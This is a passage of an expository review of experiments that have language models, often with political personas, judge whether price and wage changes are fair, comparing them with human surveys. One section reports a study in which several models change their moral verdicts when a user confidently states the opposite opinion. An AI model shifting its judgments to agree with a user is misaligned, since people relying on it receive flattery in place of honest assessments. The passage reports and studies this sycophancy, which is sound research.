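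To measure the effects, the authors turned the answers into numbers, from 1 for "Very Unfair" to 4 for "Completely Fair", and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from the persona and the size of the price increase. Each persona gave the same number of answers at each price, so its average rating can be calculated from the published coefficients. The table compares these averages with GPT-3's answers to the original $20 question.

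| Persona | GPT-3, increase to $20 | GPT-4, average rating over all four prices |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist | Very unfair | 1.25 |
| Leftist | Unfair | 1.30 |
| Liberal | Unfair | 1.95 |
| Moderate | Acceptable | 2.69 |
| Conservative | Unfair | 2.99 |
| Libertarian | Acceptable | 3.55 |

GPT-4's average ratings rise steadily from the socialist persona to the libertarian one and cover most of the scale. At least three-quarters of the socialist persona's answers must have been "Very Unfair", since every other answer scores at least a point higher. At least 55% of the libertarian persona's answers must have been "Completely Fair", since no other answer scores above 3. Only half of its answers concerned the two smaller increases, so it must have rated some of the increases to $40 or $100 completely fair, whereas GPT-3's libertarian persona rated both unfair.

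### How little the price mattered to GPT-4

Each extra dollar lowered GPT-4's rating by 0.006 points in the original vignette, and by 0.004 to 0.009 points in three follow-up experiments with translated or rewritten versions. One point separates neighbouring answers, such as "Unfair" and "Acceptable". In the original vignette, raising the price of a $15 shovel to $100 instead of $20 therefore lowered the average rating by 80 × 0.006 = 0.48 points, about half the distance between two answers. Across all four experiments, the drop ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 points.

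The persona had a much larger effect on the ratings than the price did. The socialist and libertarian averages are 2.3 points apart. Even the liberal and conservative averages differ by about one point, roughly twice the effect of going from $20 to $100. The persona accounts for 80% of the variation in ratings and the price for 4%.

These shares depend on the six personas, which the researchers chose and weighted equally, even though few people hold some of the positions. A group made up mostly of moderates would vary less in its politics, so the price would account for a larger share. The scale also partly explains the small price effect. A persona that already answers "Very Unfair" at $16 can't give a harsher answer at $100, and two of the six personas were close to that limit on average.

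A single number per dollar is also accurate only if every extra dollar has the same effect. That wasn't true of GPT-3 in 2023, when the moderate and libertarian personas accepted $20 and rejected $40. If GPT-4's moderate persona also changed its answer between $20 and $40, a straight line fitted across all four prices would spread that sudden drop over the whole range from $16 to $100. The coefficient is therefore a poor guide to the model's answer at a particular price, such as $25.

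People seem to give the size of an increase more weight than the model does. In the 2020 American survey, 43% objected to raising the price of hand sanitizer to $4, and 86% objected to raising it to $10. (Going from $3 to $4 is the same proportional increase as going from $15 to $20.) Politics mattered less among people than in the model. The odds of a harsher rating were roughly half as high for very conservative respondents as for very liberal ones, which would lower a 60% chance, for example, to about 43%. GPT-4's left-leaning personas always objected to the $20 shovel, while its conservative persona seems to have accepted it nearly always.

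The comparison is rough because the goods differ and hand sanitizer was scarce during a pandemic. But it suggests that GPT-4 gets the direction of both effects right and their relative size wrong. An economist who used the simulation to plan a survey might decide to recruit people with a wide range of politics but test only one price, although the 2020 results suggest that she would learn a good deal from varying the price.

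### The conservative persona changed sides

In the 2023 paper, the conservative persona rejected even a $16 shovel. In the 2026 paper, its average rating is almost exactly "Acceptable", and Horton and his co-authors report that it objected to $100, nearly seven times the usual price, in only a few of its answers. They reprint the old GPT-3 chart in an appendix but don't comment on the reversal when they describe the new shovel results.

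The model is the most obvious cause, though other things changed too. The 2026 vignette lists the answers from "Very Unfair" to "Completely Fair", while the 2023 version, like the original survey, started with "Completely Fair". The wording of the political personas may also have differed, since the 2023 paper does not give it exactly. Nobody has published a test that changes only the model. Park came closest, but his summary does not include his conservative persona's answers.

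Conservatives in the 2020 survey were more tolerant of price increases than liberals, which matches the direction of GPT-4's answers. The puzzle that Horton proposed for further research in 2023 was therefore probably a peculiarity of GPT-3. A researcher who followed it up with a human survey would have learned something about conservatives, but would have spent money on a question that no longer arises with a newer model.

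GPT-4's conservative persona may still be unrealistic. The conservative Americans in the 2020 survey judged the large increase much more harshly than the small one, but GPT-4's persona mostly accepted a far larger increase. GPT-3's conservative may be too strict, and GPT-4's may be too lenient. Both are possible because the prompts describe the persona only as "conservative", without giving an income, age, country or any experience of buying shovels in a storm.

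Versions of one company's model disagree, which also limits what a single model can show. In other experiments in the 2026 paper, the authors used several models, and they repeated one experiment, about hiring a dishwasher, on 43 models. For the shovel question, they report results only for GPT-4. They concede that even their updated experiments will become dated as developers release new models, and GPT-4 was already old when they last updated the paper. Current models' results could differ from GPT-4's as much as GPT-4's differ from GPT-3's.

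### One human figure for 24 combinations

The 1986 survey asked about only one new price. Of the 24 combinations in the 2026 experiment, 18 use prices that the survey did not ask about ($16, $40 or $100). The other six use the survey's price, but the survey did not report separate figures for socialists, moderates or libertarians, so its 82% can be compared only with a weighted average of the six personas' answers.

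The comparison weights each persona's rate of objecting to the $20 price by the share of the population that the persona represents. To match the survey, the six weighted rates must add up to 82%, and the weights must add up to 100%. These two equations cannot determine six weights. For example, if the three left-leaning personas always object and the other three never do, any population that is 82% left-leaning will match the survey exactly, however that 82% divides between liberals, leftists and socialists. If the moderate persona instead objects in 20% of runs, a population of about 78% left-leaning people and 22% moderates will also match.

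The 2026 paper drops Horton's assumption of a national sample and suggests that an urban sample may have leaned left, which would fit with the left-leaning personas' objections. The paper calls this idea speculative. The sample would also have had to lean surprisingly far left to reach 78% or 82%. An explanation that assumes less is that many moderate and conservative Canadians also objected in 1986, and that GPT-4's right-leaning personas are more tolerant than those Canadians were.

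The money-splitting games allowed a much better test, because the authors had human results for six of them. They looked for the mixture of selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded personas that came closest to all six results, then tried that mixture on a different set of games. Its error, measured as the average squared difference from people's choices, was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. Nobody can run this test on the shovel results, because there is only one human figure, and fitting the mixture would use it up. A researcher would need new human answers for at least some of the other prices, with the respondents' politics recorded.

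The 2026 shovel experiment also has no condition without a persona, so it cannot show how GPT-4 answers when someone simply asks whether the hardware store acted fairly. The moderate persona is no substitute, since "You are a moderate" is an instruction like the others. Horton and his co-authors did include a condition without personas in the money-splitting games, and there the models made quite different choices from people and sometimes from each other. Llama-3-70B tended to take more for itself, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. Testing only the personas would not have revealed these differences.

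*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a study of company fees that compares language models with people more closely. The study covered 19 fees in seven industries, including hotel resort fees and licensing fees for rental cars. Researchers recruited 400 Americans online and asked each person to judge one randomly chosen fee from each of six industries. They averaged the six ratings into an overall fairness score and compared it with the score of a "digital twin", a language model prompted to answer as that particular person would. Each model score is therefore paired with a human score, and neither depends on the mix of political views in Toronto. However, the study did not use the 1986 vignettes, and a fee differs from a price that goes up during a shortage.

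As of 2026, the two Horton papers and Park's report appear to be the only published studies that put the 1986 price vignettes to language models. Their results come from only one of those vignettes and variations on it. None of the three reports an answer to the lettuce question, so the answers from Mistral and from the left-leaning personas of GPT-3 and GPT-4 could reflect either dual entitlement or a rejection of every price increase.

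## What it means for model answers to agree with human answers

Horton and his co-authors call the results of their simulations, including the one about snow shovels, "qualitatively similar" to those of the original studies. That phrase could describe several kinds of agreement, and a model can show one without the others. It might object to the price rise, as most people do, or object about as often as people do. It might also spread its answers over the four options as people do, or object to and accept the same price rises as people.

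### Four kinds of agreement

Let *h* be the share of people who rate an action unfair or very unfair, and *m* the share of a model's answers with either rating. Let *h*ₖ and *m*ₖ be the shares for answer *k* alone, where *k* is one of the four answers from "completely fair" to "very unfair". With several vignettes, *h*ᵥ and *m*ᵥ are the values of *h* and *m* for vignette *v*.

| Agreement in | Measure |
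|---|---|
| Direction | Whether *h* and *m* are on the same side of 50% |
| Level | The gap between *h* and *m* |
| Distribution | Half the sum of the gaps between *h*ₖ and *m*ₖ over the four answers |
| Pattern | The average of (*h*ᵥ − *m*ᵥ)² over the vignettes |

The measure for distribution is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match that of people's answers. In an invented example, 8% of people answer "completely fair", 10% "acceptable", 42% "unfair" and 40% "very unfair", while the model answers "acceptable" 18% of the time and "unfair" 82% of the time. The level is the same, because 82% of answers in both cases are "unfair" or "very unfair", but 48% of the model's answers would have to change.

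Testing whether a model matches the pattern of human answers requires more than one vignette. For four price rises from 1986, the shares of people who objected were 82% (shovels), 79% (peanut butter already in stock), 21% (lettuce) and 25% (a rent increase that covered higher costs). A model that objected to all four in 82% of runs would match the shovel figure, but its typical miss across the four (the square root of its average squared error) would be about 42 percentage points. A model that answered at random and objected half the time would typically miss by only 29 points. A model that always followed dual entitlement would still miss by 21 points, because it would answer each vignette the same way in every run, while people were divided.

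No model should be expected to match the survey result exactly. With 107 respondents, the survey has a sampling error of about four points, so even a model with exactly the right probability would usually differ from the result by a few points.

The shovel experiments tested whether models matched the direction of human judgments and, loosely, their level. Mistral agreed with the 1986 majority under every persona, but GPT-3 did not under its moderate and libertarian personas. GPT-4's three left-leaning personas always objected to the $20 price, so at least half of its answers were objections if all six personas count equally, but that doesn't establish that a majority were. The only published estimate of level is Horton's for GPT-3, which was at least 19 points below the 82% who objected in 1986.

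Nobody can test agreement in distribution against the 1986 survey, because its published results combine the four answers into two groups. Nobody has tested agreement in pattern either. Horton and his co-authors varied the vignette, for example with a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, but they compared GPT-4's answers with its answers about the shovels, not with human answers.

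### Why matching the 82% is easy

Suppose one persona always objects to the $20 shovel and another never does. If 82% of the answers in a sample come from the first persona and 18% from the second, the sample reproduces the human figure exactly.

Matching the human figure with a mixture of two personas is not evidence that the model agrees with people, because the researcher uses that figure to choose the weights. If the personas object at rates *a* and *b*, a weight of (*h* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*) on the first reproduces a human rate of *h*, and this is a possible weight whenever *h* lies between *b* and *a*. For example, if one persona always objects and the other never does, weights of 30% and 70% would have fitted just as well had only 30% of Canadians objected.

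A mixture of personas can match the full distribution of answers to one vignette just as easily, since four personas that each always give a different one of the four answers can reproduce any split. Matching several vignettes with the same weights is harder. If one persona objects to every price increase, another objects to none, and the weights are set so that 82% of the sample objects in one vignette, then 82% will also object to the lettuce price increase. Only 21% of people did.

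The number of personas also affects how much evidence a good fit provides. Six personas have five adjustable weights, since the sixth follows from the others, and five weights can often match any five human figures. With Horton's six political personas, a good fit would therefore start to be informative only at around six vignettes.

### Fitting on one task and testing on another

The remedy is to choose the weights using one task and then test how well the same weights predict answers on another. Horton and his co-authors did this with the money-splitting games.

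The researchers began with six games in which one player chooses between two divisions. In one game, she can take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. The shares of people who chose the option labelled "Left" in the six games were 52, 67, 27, 100, 78 and 68%. The researchers gave each model three personas: one that cared only about fairness between the players, one that cared only about the total payoff, and one that cared only about its own payoff. They then weighted the personas' answers to match the six human figures as closely as possible. Because the three weights must sum to one, only two could be adjusted freely, so the fit could have failed.

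The test used two-stage games. The first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others, and the second player chooses without knowing what the first has done. The researchers drew 100 agents for each model according to the fitted weights. The errors given earlier, 0.094 for the mixture and 0.182 for the same models without personas, come from this test.

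This is real evidence, because the human answers to the second set of games played no part in choosing the weights. But the result is modest. The typical miss fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31. Guessing that half of all people choose "Left" would have given an average squared error of 0.074 on the first six games. That guess might do worse on the second set, but comparing the mixture with models that have no personas doesn't show that the mixture beats the guess.

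The fitted weights also aren't reliable estimates of the proportions of selfish and fair-minded people in the population. For three of the four models, the best mixture contained no fair-minded agents, only selfish ones and ones that favored the largest total. The weights correct for how these models play their assigned roles.

An equivalent test for prices would use personas taken from theories of fairness instead of political labels. A simple version, without a language model, could use three idealized respondents. The first follows dual entitlement, the second objects to every price rise, and the third accepts any price. Only the second objects to the lettuce price, and 21% of people objected to it in 1986, so that group gets a weight of 21%. The first and second both object to the shovel price, as did 82% of people, so the first group gets 61% and the third gets the remaining 18%. These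 weights then give predictions for other vignettes.

| Vignette not used in the fit | Mixture predicts "unfair" | Said "unfair" in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Store raises the price of peanut butter it already has | 82% | 79% |
| Landlord raises the rent because the tenant now works nearby | 82% | 91% |
| Landlord passes on higher costs | 21% | 25% |
| Grocer charges 25% more for scarce apples | 82% | 63% |
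| Factory keeps its price when its costs fall | 0% | 47% |

The first four predictions are typically off by 11 points. The last fails completely, and no choice of weights could correct it, because all three respondents accept a firm that keeps its savings. A researcher would have to add a respondent who expects the firm to share its savings, then test the new mixture on vignettes that had not been used before.

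The researcher would give a language model these respondents as personas and measure how often each one objects, since the model may not follow its instructions perfectly. She would fit the weights on some vignettes and test them on others that differ in structure, such as those about wages. She should also report the error of the model without personas and the error of a constant guess. Some of the test vignettes should be new, with new human answers, because the 1986 results may be in the model's training data.

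### Models that nearly always give the same answer

Researchers need personas partly because a model's answers often vary little without them. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) documented this in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They tested text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 that Horton used in his shovel experiment. (This is Peter Park, not the Park who repeated Horton's experiments.) They gave the model 14 psychology studies that a large replication project had recently repeated with people, and ran each about 1,000 times at temperature 1.

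In six of the 14 studies, the model gave the same answer in at least 99% of runs to a central question on which people had disagreed. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste and morality as if each had one right answer. In one study, people could save money by travelling to a distant branch of a shop. When the saving was on a cheap item, 49% said they would go, compared with 32% when it was on an expensive item. The model chose to go in every run of both versions, so its answers did not reproduce the study's main finding, that people respond to how large a saving looks relative to the price.

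Another study concerned a company chairman whose decision has a harmful side effect. On a seven-point scale, 49% of people gave him the maximum blame, and most of the rest chose the few points just below it. The model gave the maximum in all 520 runs. It agreed with people in direction, since both blamed the chairman, but 51% of its answers would have had to change to match the human distribution.

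Describing a different random person in each prompt, by race, age, religion and education, did not make the model's answers vary in the one case tested. The prompt asked whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The model answered no in all 982 runs, compared with 83% of people.

That model is long obsolete, but the problem may have persisted. GPT-4 gave the same answer 100 times out of 100 in about half of the shovel combinations, even at temperature 1. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked several models to divide goods among people and found that every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one in every problem. People often wanted all recipients to value their own shares equally, but the models proposed such a division only when it also left nobody preferring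 someone else's share. These significant differences are not necessarily large, and they don't show that the models' answers varied less than people's.

### Matching a population and matching a person

The most detailed recent evidence also concerns dividing goods. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 150 people who had each judged ten ways of dividing a treasure of ten items among four pirates. The prompt told respondents what each item was worth to them and which items they got. Some people said whether they found their share acceptable. Others said whether they would swap with another pirate, and declining counted as accepting their share. Each model answered the same questions as each of the 150 people, in the same order.

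The table shows how often respondents accepted five kinds of share. All values are the respondent's own. DeepSeek-70B is a medium-sized open model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra is the most recent model in the study.

| Kind of share | People | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other pirate has a better one | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Worth at least a quarter of the treasure | 66% | 58% | 47% |
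| Under a quarter, but one more item would be enough | 48% | 42% | 1% |
| Under a quarter, but no worse than the smallest pile in the most even split possible | 46% | 42% | 1% |
| Another pirate has a better one, but only because of a single item | 39% | 34% | 4% |

People's acceptance falls gradually as the shares get worse. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted all 240 shares of the first kind but only two of the 300 shares of each of the third and fourth kinds. Most of the other models were also stricter than people about the last three kinds. Temperature doesn't explain GPT-5.6-Terra's near-uniform answers within each of these kinds. The researchers ran it at temperature 1, the only setting its developer allows, and each kind covers many different treasures, so its answers had room to vary.

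Some of the newest models therefore still lack spread in their answers, but not all do. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates differ from people's by an average of five points across the five rows, and GPT-5.6-Terra's by 33. DeepSeek-70B did worse on shares of half the treasure or more, many of which it rejected. Han and colleagues found that the models with the most advanced reasoning sometimes agreed with people less than much smaller models did.

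The seven main models gave the same answer as the particular person they were paired with in 55% to 67% of cases. DeepSeek-70B matched 63% of individual answers and GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61%, although their acceptance rates are very different.

As a baseline, always giving the most common human answer to each question would have matched 81% of individual answers. Han and colleagues report the 81% alongside a test on 310 of the 1,500 answers, so it doesn't cover quite the same questions as the 55% to 67%. Of the two models they tested on that smaller set, Phi-4 matched 46% of the answers and Gemma-3 matched 56%.

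The baseline is also inflated, because on average only about four people answered each question, and each person's own answer counts toward the most common one. If four people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, the most common answer will still match about 69% of their answers on average. The 81% is best read as a ceiling for any method that gives one fixed answer to each question. The models scored well below it, so disagreement among people explains only part of the models' errors.

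Matching individuals is also a misleading goal for a model meant to represent a population. A model that always calls the shovel price increase unfair will match 82% of the people in the 1986 survey. A model that says "unfair" at random in 82% of runs reproduces the population's split, but it will match a randomly chosen person only 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time, so it scores lower than the model that always gives the same answer.

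Han and colleagues had this problem when they trained Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on 1,190 of the human answers. When asked whether a share was acceptable if the pirates could see one another's shares, Phi-4 went from mostly answering "No" to answering "Yes" every time. Its agreement with individual people's answers rose from 27% to 80% in one version of the question and from 6% to 64% in another. The model had learned which answer was more common and no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones.

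The models came closest to people on very small and very large shares, where people mostly agree with one another. If the same holds for prices, the shovel question would be one of the easier vignettes, since 82% of people gave the same verdict. The end of the car dealer's discount (42%) and the factory that kept its savings (47%) would be harder. This is a guess, because judging one's own share of a treasure differs from judging how a shop treats its customers.

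### Slight and serious unfairness

People also react more strongly the more unfair something is, and this is much less true of several models. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a punishment game. One player divides 30 points between herself and another player. An observer with 10 points can then give up a preset number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The divisions ranged from 15:15 to 20:10, and each observer judged 60 cases.

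The researchers compared 1,017 Chinese adults with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For every human participant, they gave each model a persona with that person's age, sex and scores on five psychological questionnaires. People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed nearly flat up to 20:10. The cost of punishment generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher.

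The models agree with people in direction, because they punish unequal divisions more than equal ones, but not in pattern, because they treat a difference of two points much like a difference of ten. Copying the personal details of a thousand people into the prompts brought the models closer to human behaviour, but their punishment still jumped between equal and slightly unequal divisions.

Part of the jump may come from the procedure. In the main experiment, both people and models reported their emotions before deciding. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version without the report and found that reporting emotions increased punishment in people and increased it more in three of the four models, including for slightly unequal divisions. The two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two and closer to people overall.

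A similar insensitivity to size would matter for prices. In the shovel experiment, GPT-4 generally rated larger increases as less fair than smaller ones, but the persona affected its ratings far more than the size of the increase did. Read literally, dual entitlement treats any increase that adds to the firm's profit as unfair, however small. A model could therefore follow the published rule more strictly than the public does, and agree with the theory more than with people's actual judgments.

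## How wording, answer order and persona change the answers

Some changes to a vignette alter morally relevant facts. If the hardware store's supplier had also charged $5 more, or if a buyer needed the shovel to get to a hospital, a fair-minded person would have a reason to judge the price rise differently. Other changes alter only the description, such as using a different verb or listing the same four answers in another order. A good judge would give the same answer after these changes. Framing effects reported in 1986 showed that people don't always do so, which means a model that imitates people accurately must sometimes change its answer too. Whether a given answer counts as a success therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a good judge or a stand-in for people.

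| Change to the prompt | A good judge | A faithful copy of people |
|---|---|---|
| The store's own costs rise by $5 | Becomes more tolerant | Becomes more tolerant |
| A $200 surcharge becomes the end of a $200 discount | Gives the same answer | Becomes more tolerant |
| The answers appear in reverse order | Gives the same answer | Changes slightly, if at all |
| The persona changes from socialist to libertarian | Does not apply, because the prompt asks for someone else's opinion | Changes as much as real socialists and libertarians differ |

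It isn't always obvious which facts matter. Under dual entitlement, the size of an unjustified increase is irrelevant, but most Americans in the 2020 survey treated it as important. Someone could also argue that buyers can infer the normal price from a discount, which would make the car dealer's wording a relevant fact.

Pay offers a clearer case. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked around 500 people in Germany and eleven language models to rate the fairness of various workers' wages on an 11-point scale. The descriptions varied the worker's experience, which can justify higher pay, and gender and nationality, which cannot. People's ratings did not differ significantly by the worker's gender, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta, rated the same salary 0.46 points less fair when the worker was a woman. This counts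 against the model on both aims, because gender should not affect the ratings and did not measurably affect people's. Weeber and colleagues suspect that developers' later training teaches models to favour disadvantaged groups when a prompt names them.

### A different verb and a user's opinion

In 2023, Horton worded the question with two verbs, "raises" and "changes". Both versions give the old price and the new one, so they describe the same facts. The verb changed the answer in only one of the 24 combinations of persona and price. At $20, the socialist persona answered "Unfair" when the store "changes" the price and "Very Unfair" when it "raises" the price, so it rated the increase as unfair either way. Park also found no significant effect of the verb, though he gives no figures.

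This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants consistent judgments from a model. It doesn't show whether the models match people, because nobody asked the 1986 respondents about a store that "changes" its price. Changing the verb is also a weak test of framing, because "changes" leaves $15 as the normal price, while the 1986 framing effects came from descriptions that made a different price or wage seem normal. The car dealer's surcharge and discount would be a harder test, and human answers are available for comparison, but no published study seems to have given that pair to a language model.

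Horton reports one judgment for each combination, which could also hide smaller effects, such as a fall in the probability of "Unfair" from 90% to 60%. The larger 2026 experiment could have distinguished a difference of about 14 percentage points from chance even in the least favourable case, but it used only the wording "raises".

Adding other text that doesn't change the facts can have a large effect on recent models' answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models 240 short moral situations and recorded whether each model called the action wrong or acceptable. They then replayed the conversation and asked again, both with and without one added line from the user.

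When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the comparison, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 25 points more often. Claude Opus 5 showed no shift. When the user only expressed some doubt, the shift was 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the models, sensitivity to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to sensitivity to doubt, so a model unaffected by one irrelevant change may still be affected by another.

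The added opinion shifted answers about 40 points more when a model's repeated answers were divided than when they all agreed. If changes in wording have a similar pattern, GPT-4's answers should be most stable for the combinations in which it gave the same answer 100 times, and least stable for those in which its answers were divided. But even when all 21 of Claude Sonnet 5's initial answers were the same, the added opinion still shifted its answers by about 17 points.

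### The order of the answers

The 2026 prompt lists the answers in the reverse order of the 1986 survey and Horton's 2023 prompt, so "Very Unfair" comes first and is numbered 1. Language models sometimes choose an option because of its position or number, regardless of its content.

If the models lean slightly towards the last option, the 2023 order would make them seem more critical of the store, and the 2026 order would make them seem more tolerant. The published results differ in that direction. GPT-3 apparently never chose "Completely Fair", while GPT-4's libertarian persona chose it more than half the time. If the models instead lean towards the first option, reversing the order made the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 look smaller than it is. The results don't show how much answer order affected the difference, because the model and the order changed together. Horton and his co-authors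 report no run of the new experiment with the answers in the original order.

Evidence from other questions is mixed. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers reversed the response scale for half of the answers from versions of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a normalized scale, towards whichever options came later. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the same shift on the four-point fairness scale would be 0.6 points, which is more than the 0.48-point drop in GPT-4's average rating when the price of the shovel went from $20 to $100.

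*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers three other small models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. All three showed systematic order effects on opinion questions with four options. On numbered agreement scales, though, reversing which end meant agreement generally made no significant difference. The four fairness answers in the 2026 prompt also form a scale, so their order may not have had much effect either.

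Both studies tested only small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* suggests that Phi-3-mini's small size may be one reason for its large shift. Order effects could be smaller in GPT-4 or current models, but neither study can show that.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because a model may favor one of the two words. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70% of runs when asked whether the store acted unfairly, and in 10% of runs when asked whether it acted fairly. The probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the model is biased toward "no". Asking only about unfairness would give a 70% rate of unfair judgments, and asking only about fairness would give 90%. Averaging the two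 rates, which gives 80%, removes the bias if it is equally strong in both questions.

The same remedy works for lists. Weeber and colleagues kept the numbers in place, reversed the labels, and collected answers in both orders. Horton and his co-authors could have done this without collecting more answers, by using each order for 50 of every 100. A researcher who wants to copy the 1986 survey has a further reason to use the original order, because the 82% may include a small order effect. People also tend slightly towards the last options in a survey, and in 1986 those were "unfair" and "very unfair".

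Because these experiments are cheap, a researcher can easily try many wordings and answer orders, then publish the one that gives the desired result. Horton doubted in 2023 that registering a plan in advance would help, since researchers could first run the experiment, which takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, and then register it. The 2026 paper recommends publishing the code and reporting results for many versions of the prompt. It varied the temperature, the language and the setting of the vignette, but answer order should be varied too.

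### Personas

The persona affected answers to the shovel question far more than the verb did. In 2023, replacing the liberal persona with the moderate one changed the answer at $20 from "Unfair" to "Acceptable". Changing the verb did not produce that shift at any price. In 2026, the persona accounted for most of the variation in GPT-4's ratings.

Researchers who simulate people use personas partly to produce such differences. It is unclear whether the differences between personas match the size of those between real groups, though the 2020 survey suggests that GPT-4 exaggerates them. The result means much less for researchers studying the model's own judgment, because a model that calls a $100 shovel completely fair when told to be a libertarian is following an instruction, which is not a lapse of judgment.

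A persona's political label may not mean what the researcher intends. When Horton and his co-authors translated the prompts into ten languages, the liberal persona became slightly more tolerant than the moderate one. They suggest that the political labels have different meanings outside English-speaking countries. In Europe, for example, "liberal" often refers to support for free markets. The same problem can occur in English. One of Horton's explanations for the strict answers of GPT-3's conservative persona was that the model read "conservative" as "cautious".

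Longer persona descriptions don't necessarily help. Horton and his co-authors cite earlier work by Manning and Horton, who gave simulated players in the money-splitting games hobbies and favourite television shows. These details did little to bring the players' choices closer to people's, but instructions about what a player cared about did bring them closer. The authors argue that an instruction such as "You only care about fairness between players" is easier for a model to follow than "respond as a 30-year-old male", because the model doesn't have to infer what a 30-year-old man would want. A short label may also produce a caricature of the group.

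### Pay and prices under inflation

The same set of answers can look good or bad depending on the aim, as a study of money illusion shows. Money illusion also appeared in the 1986 questions about wages. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave questions from the 1997 survey by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used twelve scenarios and no personas, and each model answered each scenario ten times, in separate chats.

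Three of the questions concern two women who start on the same salary. Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation. Barbara gets 5% in a year with 4% inflation, so her pay buys only about 1% more than before. A fourth concerns the armchair whose price has risen 25%, along with all incomes and other prices. The last compares two publishing firms. Ablex gives half its editors a 6% raise and the other half 1% when there is no inflation. Booklink gives 15% and 10% when inflation is 9%.

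| Question | Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was doing better in economic terms? | Ann | 98% | 71% |
| Who was happier? | Barbara | 53% | 64% |
| Who was more likely to leave for another job? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Are you more or less likely to buy the armchair now? | Less likely | 33% | 38% |
| Which firm was likely to have more morale problems? | Ablex | 60% | 49% |

The models almost always answered correctly that Ann was doing better. The human respondents got this right less often, so the models' answers differed from theirs. On the armchair question, the models' answers were close to people's.

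The question about the two firms comes closest to asking about fairness. After inflation, Booklink's raises are worth about 5.5% and 0.9%, almost the same as Ablex's. Someone who looked only at purchasing power would expect similar resentment in both firms. That was the answer in 33% of the models' responses and 43% of people's. Most of the other answers named Ablex, where the lower raise is a conspicuous 1%. But the question is about how the editors would feel, so a model that picks Ablex may simply be drawing on the fact that people suffer from money illusion. The same is true of the question about who was happier. Ciganovic and colleagues did not ask whether either firm had acted fairly, so the study gives only indirect evidence about judgments of fair pay.

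The clearest test of framing concerns a contract to sell computers in two years' time, with prices expected to rise by about 20%. The seller can fix the price at $1,200 now or take the market price on delivery. When the description stressed that the market price would protect the seller's real profit, the models chose it every time, as did 81% of people. When the same choice was described in dollar amounts, 60% of the models' answers and 59% of people's favoured the market price. The wording therefore shifted the models' answers by 40 percentage points and people's by 22. The models showed the same framing effect as people, but more strongly, which is a failure if they are meant to judge fairness and only a partial success if they are meant to reproduce human answers.

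These percentages are less precise than they look. Ciganovic and colleagues pool the 60 answers to each question, ten from each of six models, without showing the results for each model. If two models always said "less likely" to buy the armchair and the other four never did, the total would be 33%. The statistical tests treat the answers as 60 independent observations, although the ten answers from one model may be nearly identical. In early trials the models often avoided a direct answer, so the researchers had to tell them to answer in the requested format. Some answers identified the money illusion or cited the 1997 study, so memorization may have contributed to the results.

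### What a model assumes about a $100 shovel

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that changing a price in a prompt also changes what the model assumes about the rest of the situation, most of which the prompt leaves unstated.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, prices between zero and twice the normal price for 40 supermarket products, from raspberries to batteries, and asked it to fill in missing details. As the price rose, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a rival brand, and more days before the product expired. These guesses are reasonable, since expensive products in real shops tend to have expensive rivals. But they spoil the experiment, because a customer who also sees high rival prices is not responding to the product's price alone.

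Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy each product, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. As prices rose, people chose to buy less often, while the model chose to buy more often at first and then less often.

The underlying problem is that one prompt can express two questions. In the notation of causal inference, P(*Y* | *D*) is the probability of an outcome *Y* when someone observes the price *D*, and P(*Y* | do(*D*)) is its probability when someone sets the price to *D* and changes nothing else. An experimenter wants to know what happens when the price is set, but a model has learned mostly from text about prices as they occur in the world, which suits the question about observed prices. If the two questions have different answers, no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

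The shovel question states the old price, but the model has to guess what the store paid for the shovels, how bad the storm was, how many shovels are left and what other shops charge. An increase from $15 to $20 after a storm is easy to imagine, while an increase to $100 suggests something more unusual, perhaps a disaster that has cut off supplies and driven up wholesale prices.

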